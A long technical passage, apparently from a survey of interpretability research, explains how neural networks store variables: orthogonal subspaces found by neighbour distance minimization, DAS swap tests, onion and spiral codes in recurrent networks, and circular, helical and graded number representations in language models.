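DAS needs a hypothesis about which variable to look for. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2026) instead first investigates whether the state divides naturally into orthogonal subspaces, using a method called *neighbour distance minimization*, and then what each subspace holds.

One hypothesis is that many features come in groups in which only one can be active at a time. For example, if the previous word is "the", it can't be any other word. Only features in the same group can overlap with little interference, so a network might give each group its own subspace, orthogonal to the others.

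In the earlier example, rock, paper and scissors shared a plane perpendicular to the line for heads and tails. If we project states onto that plane, they fall on three lines, so each state has others close by. If we project them onto a plane that mixes the two games, they spread out, and each state's nearest neighbour is typically further away.

The method therefore looks for the rotation that brings neighbours closest together. It divides the rotated coordinates into blocks and solves

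$$\min_{R}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ \min_{u \neq t}\ \mathrm{dist}\big(R_q h^{(t)},\ R_q h^{(u)}\big),$$

where $h^{(1)}, \dots, h^{(N)}$ are states from ordinary text, $R$ is an orthogonal matrix, and $R_q$ contains the rows of $R$ that belong to block $q$. There is also an argument from information theory. Short distances between neighbours indicate low entropy, and a rotation can't change the entropy of the state as a whole. Lowering the entropy within the blocks therefore makes them less dependent on each other. To find the block sizes, Huang and Hahn start with many small blocks and merge any two that still share too much information.

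The first test of the method used a small network that stores 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features form two groups of 20, with at most one feature active in each group. The trained network kept the two groups in orthogonal subspaces, and the method recovered both subspaces almost perfectly from the states alone.

In GPT-2 Small, Huang and Hahn used five pieces of information that earlier research had traced through the model, such as the identity of the previous token or the position of a sentence's subject. For each one, they swapped the blocks one at a time and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly the effect was distributed among them. The coefficient is 0 if every block has the same effect and close to 1 if a single block has nearly all of it. Huang and Hahn regard anything above 0.6 as satisfactory.

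Huang and Hahn's partition averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for subspaces built from clusters of SAE features, 0.38 for the better of two principal-component partitions, and 0.21 for random rotations. These averages include versions that adjust for the size and variance of the blocks. Without the adjustments, their partition scored only 0.50 on the subject's name, and the SAE clusters did better on two of the five tests. Huang and Hahn also chose the settings that did best on these tests, so their average is probably somewhat too high.

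A concentrated effect shows that most of a variable lies in one block, but the block may also hold other variables. An experiment with Qwen2.5 1.5B comes closer to testing whether it does. The prompt falsely states that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and later asks which prize he won. The model can give the prompt's answer or the one it learned in training, and it gives the prompt's about 60% of the time. Huang and Hahn found a block of 256 dimensions, out of 1,536, that affected only the use of learned knowledge. When they replaced the block's state with one from a prompt about an invented person, the model always gave the prompt's answer. Replacing it with one from a prompt where only the first mention of the person was corrupted, which breaks the link to the false statement, had no effect. A different block of 64 dimensions affected only the use of information from the prompt.

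These results fit the kind of superposition that most favours subspace swaps, in which features overlap within variables but not between them. They don't show that a whole layer is organized this way. The search assumes that the blocks are orthogonal, so it can't detect blocks that aren't. Its smallest blocks have 32 dimensions, so GPT-2's 768-dimensional state can hold at most 24. Some small blocks had no clear interpretation. And since the method merges blocks that share information, it would tend to keep a city's country and language in one block even if the model could change them separately.

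### How many features the tests vary

RAVEL tests at most six attributes of an entity, and the other benchmarks test fewer variables, while a layer may store many thousands of features. Success on these benchmarks shows that linear subspaces can separate a few named variables from each other, but the layer's other features could still be in heavy superposition.

Multi-task DAS trains a separate subspace for each attribute and doesn't require the subspaces to be orthogonal to each other, so its results don't show that one rotation could hold even the named variables in separate subspaces. For most attributes, Huang and colleagues got the best scores with subspaces of 512 or 2,048 dimensions. Llama's state has 4,096 dimensions, enough for only two orthogonal subspaces of the larger size, and a city has six attributes.

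Separate searches can return subspaces that do much the same thing. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, used Boundless DAS to study how models choose a pronoun. For example, a text might call a technician "they" and then a customer "she", and the model must pick a pronoun for the technician. It could retrieve the pronoun used for the technician, copy the most recent one, or follow the stereotype that technicians are men. In six models, swaps for each of the three mechanisms reached an IIA between 0.60 and 1.00 at the best layer.

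Trinley and colleagues then froze each learned rotation and tested it on data designed for the other mechanisms. The rotation for copying the most recent pronoun behaved differently from the rotations for the technician's own pronoun and for the stereotype, which tended to score high or low on the same data. Trinley and colleagues describe these two as one overlapping subspace, so the three rotations did not identify three separate locations even though each had a good IIA.

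Testing several concepts at once can also show that an SAE feature which responds to only one concept changes others when steered. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences that varied in voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained SAEs on the states of two language models. Most SAE features tracked only one of the four concepts. But steering the best feature for a concept usually changed the other concepts more in total than it changed the target. That total covers seven to nine alternatives, such as "past tense" and "passive voice", so the effect on each was smaller. The researchers also set each feature to five times its largest value in the training data, and edits that large can cause interference that an ordinary swap wouldn't.

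RAVEL's prompts vary in more than its six attributes. Many of the source prompts are Wikipedia sentences that mention the second city, so the base and the source can also differ in topic, style and grammar. This makes the task harder for multi-task DAS than swapping between two copies of one template. But the Iso score covers only the listed attributes. If the swap carried over part of the Wikipedia sentence's style, the score wouldn't show it unless the model also gave a wrong answer about the city. Trinley and colleagues likewise included up to five distracting sentences about another person, but most of these repeat the same kind of information.

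A more direct test would fix the layer and the target, and increase the number of other features that differ between base and source. The number of features stored matters less, because overlap between features grows only with the square root of the logarithm of that number. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a synthetic benchmark for SAEs that has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, a typical feature's largest overlap with any other is about 0.15. A billion features in about 2,000 dimensions would overlap by roughly the same amount.

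By the earlier estimate, if 40 features differ, swapping an unrelated subspace with 5% of the dimensions introduces an error longer than any single feature's direction. If a learned subspace of that size kept its IIA while hundreds of features varied, the network would have to store the variable nearly at right angles to those features or ignore most of the error in its later layers.

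## When scale marks the position: the repeat task in recurrent networks

The overlapping features in the earlier examples had different directions. A network can also store several variables along the same directions and distinguish them only by scale, in which case no linear subspace isolates any one of them. Csordás and colleagues found the main known example of such a code in small recurrent networks.

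### Looking for a subspace for each position

A recurrent network reads its input one token at a time and updates a single state after each token. Csordás and colleagues trained a common type, the *gated recurrent unit* (GRU), to repeat sequences. Each sequence had one to nine tokens, chosen at random from 30 symbols, with repeats allowed. After a marker, the network had to output the tokens in their original order. At each output step, it received its previous output as input, which I'll call *feedback*.

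When the network switches from reading to repeating, it keeps only its state at the end of the sequence, so that state has to hold every token and its position. The causal variables are the token at position 1, the token at position 2, and so on.

The researchers first guessed that each position has its own linear subspace. To test this, they used a variant of DAS that learns both a rotation of the state and an assignment of each rotated coordinate to one position or to none. Unassigned coordinates can hold other information, such as sequence length. Learning the assignment allows subspaces of different sizes, which matters because every sequence has a first token and few are long enough to have a ninth.

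Suppose the target output is BDAC and the intervention changes the first and third positions. The base sequence matches the target everywhere except those positions (for example, QDYC), and the source sequence matches it only at those positions (for example, BKAM). If the subspaces are right, copying the contents of the subspaces for those two positions from source to base makes the network output BDAC. Patching the whole state would give BKAM.

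The second guess was that the network stores *pairs* of neighbouring tokens. Pairs are useful with feedback, because a network that has just output D can find the pair that begins with D and output its second token. (If D occurs twice, the network would need a further mechanism.) If the network stores pairs, changing one token requires swapping two subspaces, one for each pair that contains it.

The table gives the share of sequences for which the network's entire output was correct, averaged over five training runs. The last row is for a method based on scale, described below.

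| Width | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat task, no intervention | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Single-token subspaces | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Token-pair subspaces | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Scale-based edits | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The widest networks give each position its own subspace. At width 256, swapping single tokens mostly fails, but swapping pairs works. At widths 48 and 64, neither works, although the networks solve the task.

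The single-token test is harder than the pair test because it replaces about half of the positions at once and counts one mistake anywhere as a failure, whereas the pair test changes one token at a time. The 0.01 for pairs in the smallest networks is therefore the more informative failure.

Csordás and colleagues tested another possible explanation for the failure of DAS, that it works badly on small networks. They trained GRUs that received only blank tokens while repeating, so that the networks had no feedback. DAS then reached 0.95 with token pairs and 0.37 with single tokens at width 64, and 1.00 with both at width 128. So DAS can find subspaces in a network of width 64 when they exist. The control is uninformative at width 48, because the network without feedback did not learn the task well and no intervention scored above 0.24.

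### How the gates produce different scales

A GRU updates its state by

$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is a candidate state computed from the new token and the old state, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The *gate* $z_t$ contains a number between 0 and 1 for each entry of the state. An open gate (near 1) lets the new token in, and a closed gate (near 0) keeps the old value.

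In the network of width 1,024, the gates closed sharply, at different times for different entries. Each entry kept the value it held when its gate closed, so the network stored different positions in different entries. In the network of width 64, all the gates closed gradually and together.

Suppose for simplicity that $u_t$ depends only on the token at position $t$, and that all entries share the same gate value. That token's weight in the final state is then $z_t$ times the product of $(1 - z_{t'})$ over all later steps $t'$. With gates of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.05, the three weights are 0.61, 0.19 and 0.05. These falling gates therefore store the first token at the largest scale and each later token at a smaller one. With a constant gate of 0.5, the weights would be 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, so the last token would have the largest scale.

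Csordás and colleagues call the result an *onion representation*. Tokens share the same directions at every position, and the scale marks the position. In its simplest form,

$$h = \sum_j s_j\, e(t_j),$$

where $t_j$ is the token at position $j$, $e(t_j)$ is that token's vector, and $s_j$ is the scale for the position. This differs from storing a quantity as an amount along a direction, because here the amount tells the network where a token belongs rather than how much of something there is.

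### Why no subspace separates the positions

Take two positions with scales 1 and 0.1, and two tokens with vectors $e(A) = (1, 0)$ and $e(B) = (0, 1)$. The four possible sequences have different states:

| Sequence | State |
|---|---|
| AA | (1.1, 0) |
| AB | (1, 0.1) |
| BA | (0.1, 1) |
| BB | (0, 1.1) |

The largest entry of a state gives the first token. Subtracting that token's vector leaves a remainder whose largest entry gives the second token. For AB, the first entry is largest, so the first token is A. Subtracting (1, 0) leaves (0, 0.1), so the second token is B. The same steps decode the other three states correctly.

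Suppose AB is the base and BA is the source. Transplanting only the first token should give BB. The second entry minus the first is −0.9 in the base and 0.9 in the source, and after a swap along any line in the plane, this difference still lies between −0.9 and 0.9. The decoder outputs BB only if the difference is greater than 1, so no such swap can produce BB. For the same reason, no such swap can transplant only the second token to produce AA.

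Changing A to B moves the state by $s_1\big(e(B) - e(A)\big)$ at position 1 and by $s_2\big(e(B) - e(A)\big)$ at position 2. These two changes are parallel, so any linear swap that transplants one also transplants the other. Oblique edits don't help either, because they can only separate directions that aren't parallel.

The code fits the additive model of superposition if each combination of a token and a position counts as a feature, because the state is then a weighted sum of feature directions. Only the readout has to be nonlinear, as in the earlier example of a neuron that stored $f_1 + 2f_2$. A network can therefore satisfy the additive half of the linear representation hypothesis while storing variables that no linear probe can isolate.

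### Editing one layer of the onion

A researcher who knows the code can still change one token. To replace the token $t_j$ at position $j$ with a new token $t'$, add the difference between their vectors at the right scale:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + s_j\big(e(t') - e(t_j)\big).$$

In the example, turning AB into BB means adding $1 \times (-1, 1)$ to (1, 0.1), which gives (0, 1.1). Turning AB into AA means adding $0.1 \times (1, -1)$, which gives (1.1, 0).

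To make the edit, we have to know which token is already there. If we only add $0.1\,e(A)$ to AB, we get (1.1, 0.1). Subtracting the first A leaves (0.1, 0.1), which fits A and B equally well as the second token. In the experiments, the current token was available from the input. Finding it from the state alone requires decoding every earlier token first, so the edit adds a vector that depends nonlinearly on the state.

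Csordás and colleagues learned a vector for each of the 30 tokens and fitted the scale as

$$s_j = g \odot \gamma^j + \beta j + b,$$

where $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$ each have one learned number per entry of the state. The GRU's own weights stayed frozen. As the last row of the table shows, these edits succeeded 83% of the time at width 48 and 87% at width 64.

Fixing $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1, which removes the learned decay, gave an accuracy of only 21%. With those values the scale still changes by a constant amount per position, and the freely learned token vectors can absorb any other slope. The drop to 21% therefore suggests that the edit needs the exponential decay, not just a scale that changes with position.

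A subspace swap copies numbers from the source state, while this edit uses the source only to choose which learned vector to add. The researchers prove that the edit is equivalent to decoding both states into lists of token vectors, swapping one entry, and rebuilding the state. But the learned vectors could in principle steer the output without matching anything the network itself writes. The edit limits this risk because the same vector for a token has to work at all nine positions. Flexible nonlinear maps have no such limit, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports an IIA above 80% for them even in randomly initialized networks.

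### Why the edit also works on wide networks

Scale-based edits succeed 94% of the time at width 1,024, where each position has its own subspace. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that a network uses an onion code.

The reason is that $s_j$ contains a separate scale for each entry of the state. If the first entry had scale 1 at position 1 and 0 elsewhere, and the second had scale 1 at position 2 and 0 elsewhere, the scales would describe two separate subspaces. The fitted formula can't express such sharp changes exactly, but Csordás and colleagues suggest that it approximates them by combining many entries that decay at different rates, which works because the gates in wide networks also close in order.

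The same flexibility slightly weakens the impossibility argument. When entries decay at different rates, a token's direction turns slightly from one position to the next, so its directions at different positions are no longer exactly parallel. Experiments with both probes and swaps are needed to determine whether a linear method can exploit the difference.

### What probes can read

Csordás and colleagues trained several probes to recover the sequence from the final state. The most specialized one classifies the dominant token, subtracts that token's learned vector at the fitted scale, and repeats. This is much like matching pursuit, except that the order in which the tokens come out is also part of the information being decoded. The table gives the results at width 64.

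| Probe | GRU trained with feedback | GRU trained without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| Feed-forward network | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| New GRU, no feedback | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| New GRU, with feedback | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Peeling probe | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The linear and feed-forward probes predict all positions at once, and both fail on the network trained with feedback. A nonlinear probe therefore also needs to carry out the right sequence of steps. The researchers' conclusion that an onion code is impossible to decode without feedback seems too strong. A deep enough feed-forward network could carry out the peeling steps in sequence, and a new GRU without feedback recovered 25% of the sequences at width 64 and 86% at width 128. The code was evidently very hard for these probes to learn.

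At width 256, a linear probe recovered 89% of sequences, but swaps of single-token subspaces succeeded only 18% of the time. Pair swaps succeeded 97% of the time at that width, which suggests that the state stores overlapping pairs of tokens. If it stores BD and DA, changing D to K in only one of them leaves the network with contradictory information, even though a probe can read D.

### Why small networks choose this code

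Csordás and colleagues attribute the onion code to a shortage of dimensions. A linear code has to distinguish 270 directions, one for each of 30 tokens at each of nine positions, in a state of 48 or 64 dimensions. An onion code has to distinguish only 30 directions, one per token, because it uses scale to mark the position.

However, a lack of space can't fully explain the onion code at width 64. The GRU without feedback had the same width and repeated every sequence correctly, using a code that a linear probe could read 89% of the time, so there was evidently room for a mostly linear code. Feedback seems to matter because it makes the onion code usable. The network outputs the dominant token, receives it back as input, and can then subtract it to uncover the next. A lack of space is a more plausible explanation at width 48, where the network learned the task well only with feedback.

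A toy model shows that this mechanism is sufficient. It adds each token's vector to the state at 0.4 times the previous scale. At the marker, the scale resets to −1 and shrinks in the same way, so feeding a token back subtracts exactly what the model had added. The ratio has to be below 0.5 so that all the later tokens together weigh less than the current one. At 0.4, they add up to at most two-thirds of its weight. All five trained copies of this model repeated their sequences perfectly.

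Numerical precision limits how many layers an onion code can have. At a ratio of 0.4, the ninth token has a scale of about 1/1,500. The 16-bit number format that the researchers tried has steps of 1/256 between 0.5 and 1, so a single entry could not hold all nine tokens at those scales. The GRUs still learned onion codes in this format, possibly because many entries stored redundant copies. Nobody has measured the capacity of such a code.

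A more basic limitation of an onion code is that a network looking up the seventh item would first need to remove the six above it. The code therefore suits tasks that need their items in order or in reverse order. The repeat task is one of these, which makes it unusually favourable, and it's unclear how many realistic tasks are like it.

### From onion to spiral

In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) tested the onion code on less artificial data. They studied a long short-term memory network (LSTM), another gated recurrent network, that had learned to repeat 30,000 English words as sequences of phonemes, the individual sounds of a language. They tried to change one phoneme by editing the network's state.

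The first phoneme changed the state the most, and the changes shrank towards the end of the word, as an onion code predicts. In untrained networks they stayed about the same size, so training produced the decay. But the direction of the change also depended on the position. The same phoneme changed the state in similar directions at neighbouring positions and in nearly orthogonal directions at distant ones.

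Momeni and colleagues therefore proposed a *spiral* code, in which a phoneme's vector shrinks and rotates as the phoneme's position advances. They compared edits based on each code with DAS. The results below are for edits that had to turn a real word into a nonword.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| DAS, one position per subspace | 0.000 |
| DAS, two neighbouring positions per subspace | 0.173 |
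| Onion edit | 0.631 |
| Spiral edit | 0.723 |

The spiral edit has fewer learned parameters than the onion edit, so extra flexibility doesn't explain its higher accuracy. Adding the rotation to a purely decaying scale raised accuracy from 0.64 to 0.72. The onion edit still outperformed DAS, with an accuracy of 0.57, when its phoneme vectors were averages of changes in the network's own states, with no further training. This partly addresses the worry that a learned vector might steer the network unnaturally.

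The form of the decay is less certain than in the GRU, because a scale that changed linearly with position did about as well as the full onion formula (0.66 against 0.65). All these results come from a single trained network.

The subspace result also depends on the task. When both the original and the edited sequence were real words, DAS with one position per subspace reached 0.57, while onion and spiral edits reached 0.99. The decoder was trained only on real words, so it may have corrected damaged states towards those words. Consistent with this, the spiral edit's accuracy on nonwords rose from 0.72 to 0.87 when the researchers excluded nonwords containing three-phoneme sequences absent from the training words. A DAS score of zero therefore depends on how well the decoder corrects damaged states as well as on the geometry of the code.

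### Recurrence and the direction of old inputs

Separate subspaces, spirals and onions can all arise from one simple recurrence. Suppose a network multiplies its state by a fixed matrix $W$ at each step and then adds the new token's vector, $e(t)$. A token $t$ that arrived $q$ steps ago contributes $W^q e(t)$ to the current state.

*Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) analyses a network of this type in which $W$ moves each token to new directions at every step. To read the token from $q$ steps ago, one applies $W^{-q}$ to the state, takes the inner product with each token's vector, and picks the largest. Apart from that final choice, a single linear map for each position is enough, though there is some interference.

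This decoder fails if $W$ only shrinks the state, so that $W = \gamma I$ with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Applying $W^{-q}$ then multiplies every reading by the same factor, $\gamma^{-q}$, so the same token has the largest reading for every $q$, and the decoder returns that token for every position. If $W$ also rotates the state, the directions form a spiral, and how well a linear map separates two positions depends on how far the rotation moves them apart.

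Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs Under Memory Demands*, studied which arrangement networks learn in training. Their networks had to reproduce each input after a fixed delay, and most had two dimensions. With a delay of three steps, a two-dimensional network has to hold four inputs of different ages, so their directions overlap, which the researchers call *temporal superposition*.

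Networks with linear recurrence and a linear output learned a spiral in which old inputs rotated and faded. With a ReLU at the output and inputs that were usually zero, networks stored most inputs awaiting output where their readout was negative. The ReLU sets those negative values to zero, so the inputs don't interfere until they are due to be repeated. Adding a ReLU to the recurrence too let networks erase an input abruptly once it was no longer needed.

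The longer a network has to remember features, the fewer it can keep. To keep $m$ features for a delay of $\tau$ steps, it needs to track $m(\tau + 1)$ combinations of feature and age, as Shi and colleagues point out. The two-dimensional networks that Sharma and colleagues analysed kept five features with no delay, three with a delay of one step, two with a delay of two, and only one with longer delays. However, these are selected solutions, and by the survey's count only about 8% to 54% of the trained networks showed the geometries in question.

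An input's direction changes at every step, so a subspace that holds the latest token now may hold the previous token one step later. A swap experiment with DAS therefore has to target inputs of a particular age. Averaging over several time steps could hide a variable that is linearly accessible at each of them.

### State-space models and transformers

Interest in recurrent codes has grown because state-space models and linear attention also compress a sequence into a fixed-size state. Csordás and colleagues suspected that onion codes could arise in state-space models and transformers, but didn't test either.

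*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) provides some indirect evidence against a scale code in linear attention. Its models copied sequences of 4,096 tokens. Some had one decay factor per *head*, a separate block of the state, so everything in a block faded at the same rate. Setting the decay factor to exactly 1, so that nothing faded, left accuracy unchanged to three decimal places. Such decay would be a natural way to mark order by scale, so these models must have marked order in some other way.

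Models with a separate decay factor for each channel became less accurate after the same change. That doesn't establish that they use an onion code, because 31% to 44% of their channels normally lost half their content in less than one token. Stopping the decay would fill those channels with old information that the models had never learned to handle.

The best evidence so far suggests that transformers use additive codes with a distinct vector for each position. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) approximated network states by a sum of terms, each combining an item's vector with a vector for its role, such as "third in the list" or "subject of the sentence". Replacing the states of small networks and seven large language models with these approximations barely changed the networks' behaviour. They could also edit a state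 so that a model treated "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" as "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

Momeni and colleagues note that onion and spiral codes are special cases of this formula, so a good fit to it doesn't by itself rule out an onion. A linear map can recover each item exactly only if the role vectors are linearly independent, and role vectors that differ only in length are not. Researchers therefore have to examine the role vectors themselves to know whether subspace swaps will work.

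Transformers also have less need for an onion code than recurrent networks do. They keep a separate state for every token and can attend to any earlier one, so they don't normally have to fit a whole sequence into one state. The exception would be a state that encodes several output tokens in advance, such as the parts of a long name. The model must produce those tokens in a fixed order, and it receives each one as input after producing it. The small GRUs learned to use scale under these same conditions.

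## Curved, periodic and graded variables

An onion code is nonlinear in a way that makes subspace swaps fail. Researchers also call a representation nonlinear when a variable's values lie on a curve, such as a circle, but a swap still works if the curve lies inside the subspace it replaces, because it copies the source's position in that subspace whatever shape the possible positions form. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) acknowledge both senses of the word in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. Their circular features are linear in that a low-dimensional subspace contains them, but nonlinear in that this subspace has more than one dimension.

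### A circle inside a plane

Suppose a network places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle of radius 1. Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43). The base input is about Monday and the source is about Thursday.

| Swap | New state | Distance from centre | Nearest day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plane | (−0.90, 0.43) | 1.00 | Thursday |
| First axis only | (−0.90, 0) | 0.90 | Thursday and Friday equally |
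| Second axis only | (1, 0.43) | 1.09 | Monday |

When days are represented on a circle in a plane, swapping the whole plane works for any two days, but swapping only one axis combines a coordinate from each day and usually gives a point off the circle.

Adding a fixed vector has the same problem. The vector from Monday to Thursday is (−1.90, 0.43). Adding it to Tuesday should give Friday, but it gives (−1.28, 1.22), which is 1.8 from the centre and closest to Thursday. Moving every day forward by three days requires a rotation. Testing only single directions would therefore give poor results on a variable that a two-dimensional swap handles perfectly.

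### Days and months in language models

Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They trained a linear probe to map the hidden state at the weekday's token to a circle. They then moved the state to another day's point on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the model towards the new answer almost as much as patching the whole state did.

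Clustering an SAE's directions also found the plane without labels. At layer 8 of Mistral, edits in this plane left the new answer ahead of the old one by 2.01 logits (the model's raw scores), compared with 2.58 for the trained probe. The SAE's plane also worked at layer 6, with a lead of 2.32, whereas the layer 8 probe had almost no effect there. The SAE may therefore have found a more stable description of the circle.

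Averaging away the rest of the state removes any second copy of the day. The experiment therefore shows that the plane is enough to encode the day, but not that the day is absent elsewhere. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used DAS, which leaves the rest of the base state in place. They swapped an eight-dimensional subspace at the prompt's last token, partway through layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B. The IIA was 98.7% for the starting weekday and 98.5% for the number of days to add. For months, the figures were 93.4% and 97.5%.

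These subspaces did not seem to contain the circle. Feucht and colleagues found a circle of days at the weekday's own token, but at the last token they couldn't reliably find one for the answer until layers 22 to 25, even though the answer could already be swapped by layer 18. The model appears to use ordinary addition, computing six months after August as 8 + 6 = 14, which later layers convert to February. When the researchers patched this information from month questions into plain sums, the model output the predicted total, or that total plus 100, in over 60% of cases. Totals of 9 and 21 produced different numbers, although both correspond to September.

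The model's mistakes also fit this explanation. It answered 95% of weekday questions correctly when the total stayed within one week, but only 65% when the total wrapped around. A rotation would work the same way for both kinds of question. A circle in the states is therefore weak evidence that the model computes by moving around it.

### Between two days

A swap copies a position that the network produced on a real input. Steering can also place the state between such positions, where curvature matters much more. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, gradually moved a late-layer state of Llama 3.1 8B from one day to another. The model's answer jumped between days that aren't neighbours when the state moved along a straight line, but went through the days in order when it moved along a curve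 fitted through them. The curve also kept the outputs closer to the model's natural ones, with a cumulative distance of 0.34 compared with 0.93 for the straight line.

This is a problem for straight-line steering but not for swaps, because both paths end at the same state. It is also unclear whether the points between days represent anything in the model. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, steered around the same kind of curve at layer 2 and found that the output changed little near each day and rapidly in between. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by little more than a minute at most, while an equally large move *out* of the plane changed it by one to two hours. The weekday circle thus looks more like seven separate states arranged in a ring, and swaps between real days seem a safer test than steering to points in between.

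### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, modelled the state for a number $a$ between 0 and 99 as

$$h(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^\top$$

with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each period gives a circle, and the first term moves the state steadily along a line, so the whole shape is a generalized helix. The entries in brackets are nonlinear in $a$, but the matrix $C$ is fixed. Every number's state therefore lies in a subspace of at most nine dimensions.

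To test the fit, they ran GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on a sum with the wrong first number. They then replaced the state at that number's token with a fitted state for the right number and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose. The table gives the effect at the best layer.

| Replacement state | Rise in logit |
|---|---|
| Actual state for the right number | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
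| Circles without the linear term | 6.83 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The polynomial has as many terms as the helix, so the number of dimensions can't explain the difference. Deleting the helix's subspace harmed addition about as much as deleting the entire state, which suggests that the rest of the state holds little that the model can use for addition instead.

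Other tasks gave less favourable results. When the model had to multiply by 1.5, the helix raised the logit by 5.16 and the principal components raised it by 6.65, out of a possible 7.86. A subspace that contains all the information about a number required for addition may therefore omit some that is required for multiplication.

### Counting characters

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. To do this, the model must track how many characters the current line already contains. The average states for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variance takes six dimensions, even though a linear probe, which reads along a single direction, predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985.

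The curve keeps neighbouring counts apart without making the vectors long. On a straight line, 150 evenly spaced counts would need either very long vectors or very small gaps between neighbours. The curve also helps the model compare the count with the line width. An attention head can rotate one of their curves onto the other, so that the inner product is large only when the count is just below the width. In one dimension, the comparison would multiply the two numbers, and the product would keep growing with the count.

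In one prompt, the line had 42 of a possible 50 characters, and the next word, "aluminum", didn't fit. Gurnee and colleagues subtracted the average state for the true count and added the average state for another count, at the last two tokens and in three early layers. Making this change only within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Changing the state only along the linear probe would have left the other five dimensions at the old count.

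Gurnee and colleagues also deleted the entire subspace, which hurt the model's predictions substantially only where the next token was a line break. This is useful evidence about the side effects of the deletion. They caution that a subspace found this way could in general be in superposition with many other features, but they consider that less likely here because the count is active on almost every token.

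### An amount along a direction

A network can also store a number $v$ by adding $v\,a$ to its state, where $a$ is a fixed direction. This is an ordinary linear feature, so only interference can spoil a swap along $a$.

Here the magnitude is the variable's value, so doubling the magnitude changes a count of 3 to a count of 6. In an onion code, the magnitude instead marks a token's position.

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, found that small recurrent networks used magnitudes as values. The networks read between 1 and 20 tokens and then had to output the same number. When the input and output tokens were different symbols, DAS supported an algorithm with a single count that goes up during reading and down during output. The states of one network moved along a line during reading, jumped sideways at the marker between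 reading and output, and returned along a parallel line.

In a network of width 20, the activity of two neurons closely tracked the count, but swapping both gave an IIA of only 0.40. A linear swap of one learned dimension gave 0.83. The count was thus nearly an amount along a single direction, but that direction did not line up with the neurons.

Swaps failed more often when the counts were large or far apart. Grant and colleagues call such variables *graded*, because the errors depend on the size of the numbers even though the task uses only whole numbers. This pattern is more consistent with storing the count as an amount along a direction than as one of 20 unrelated codes. But small counts were more common in the training data for both the networks and DAS, which may explain part of the pattern.

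Orthogonal swaps did poorly in a version of the task that used the same symbol for input and output. In that version, the states moved in the same direction during both phases, and their speed during output depended on the total. When Grant and colleagues allowed any invertible linear map instead of a rotation, the IIA rose above 95% both for the algorithm with one count and for an algorithm that counts inputs and outputs separately. A linear map can form the single count by subtracting one of the separate counts from the other, so the success of the swap didn't determine which algorithm the network used.

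### When the direction depends on another variable

Suppose two variables $x$ and $y$ are each 1 or −1. The network stores the product $xy$ along one direction and $y$ along another, so the state is $h = (xy,\ y)$. The first coordinate equals $x$ when $y = 1$ and $-x$ when $y = -1$.

If the base has $x = y = 1$ and the source has $x = y = -1$, their states are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Transplanting $x$ should give (−1, 1), but the first coordinate is 1 in both states, so swapping it changes nothing. In general, the swap transplants $x$ correctly when $y$ is the same in both inputs and gives the opposite value when $y$ differs. Half of the swaps are right if $y$ varies at random, but all of them are right if every prompt in the dataset has the same $y$, so the researcher would not notice the problem.

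No other linear swap works, whether orthogonal or oblique. The states (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have $x = 1$, so a projection $P$ that isolates $x$ must send them to the same point. Because $P$ is linear, it also sends them to opposite points, so that point must be zero. The same argument applies to (−1, 1) and (1, −1), which both have $x = -1$. $P$ therefore sends the whole plane to zero and copies nothing. An edit that works reads $y$ in both states and reverses the sign of the copied number if the two values of $y$ differ.

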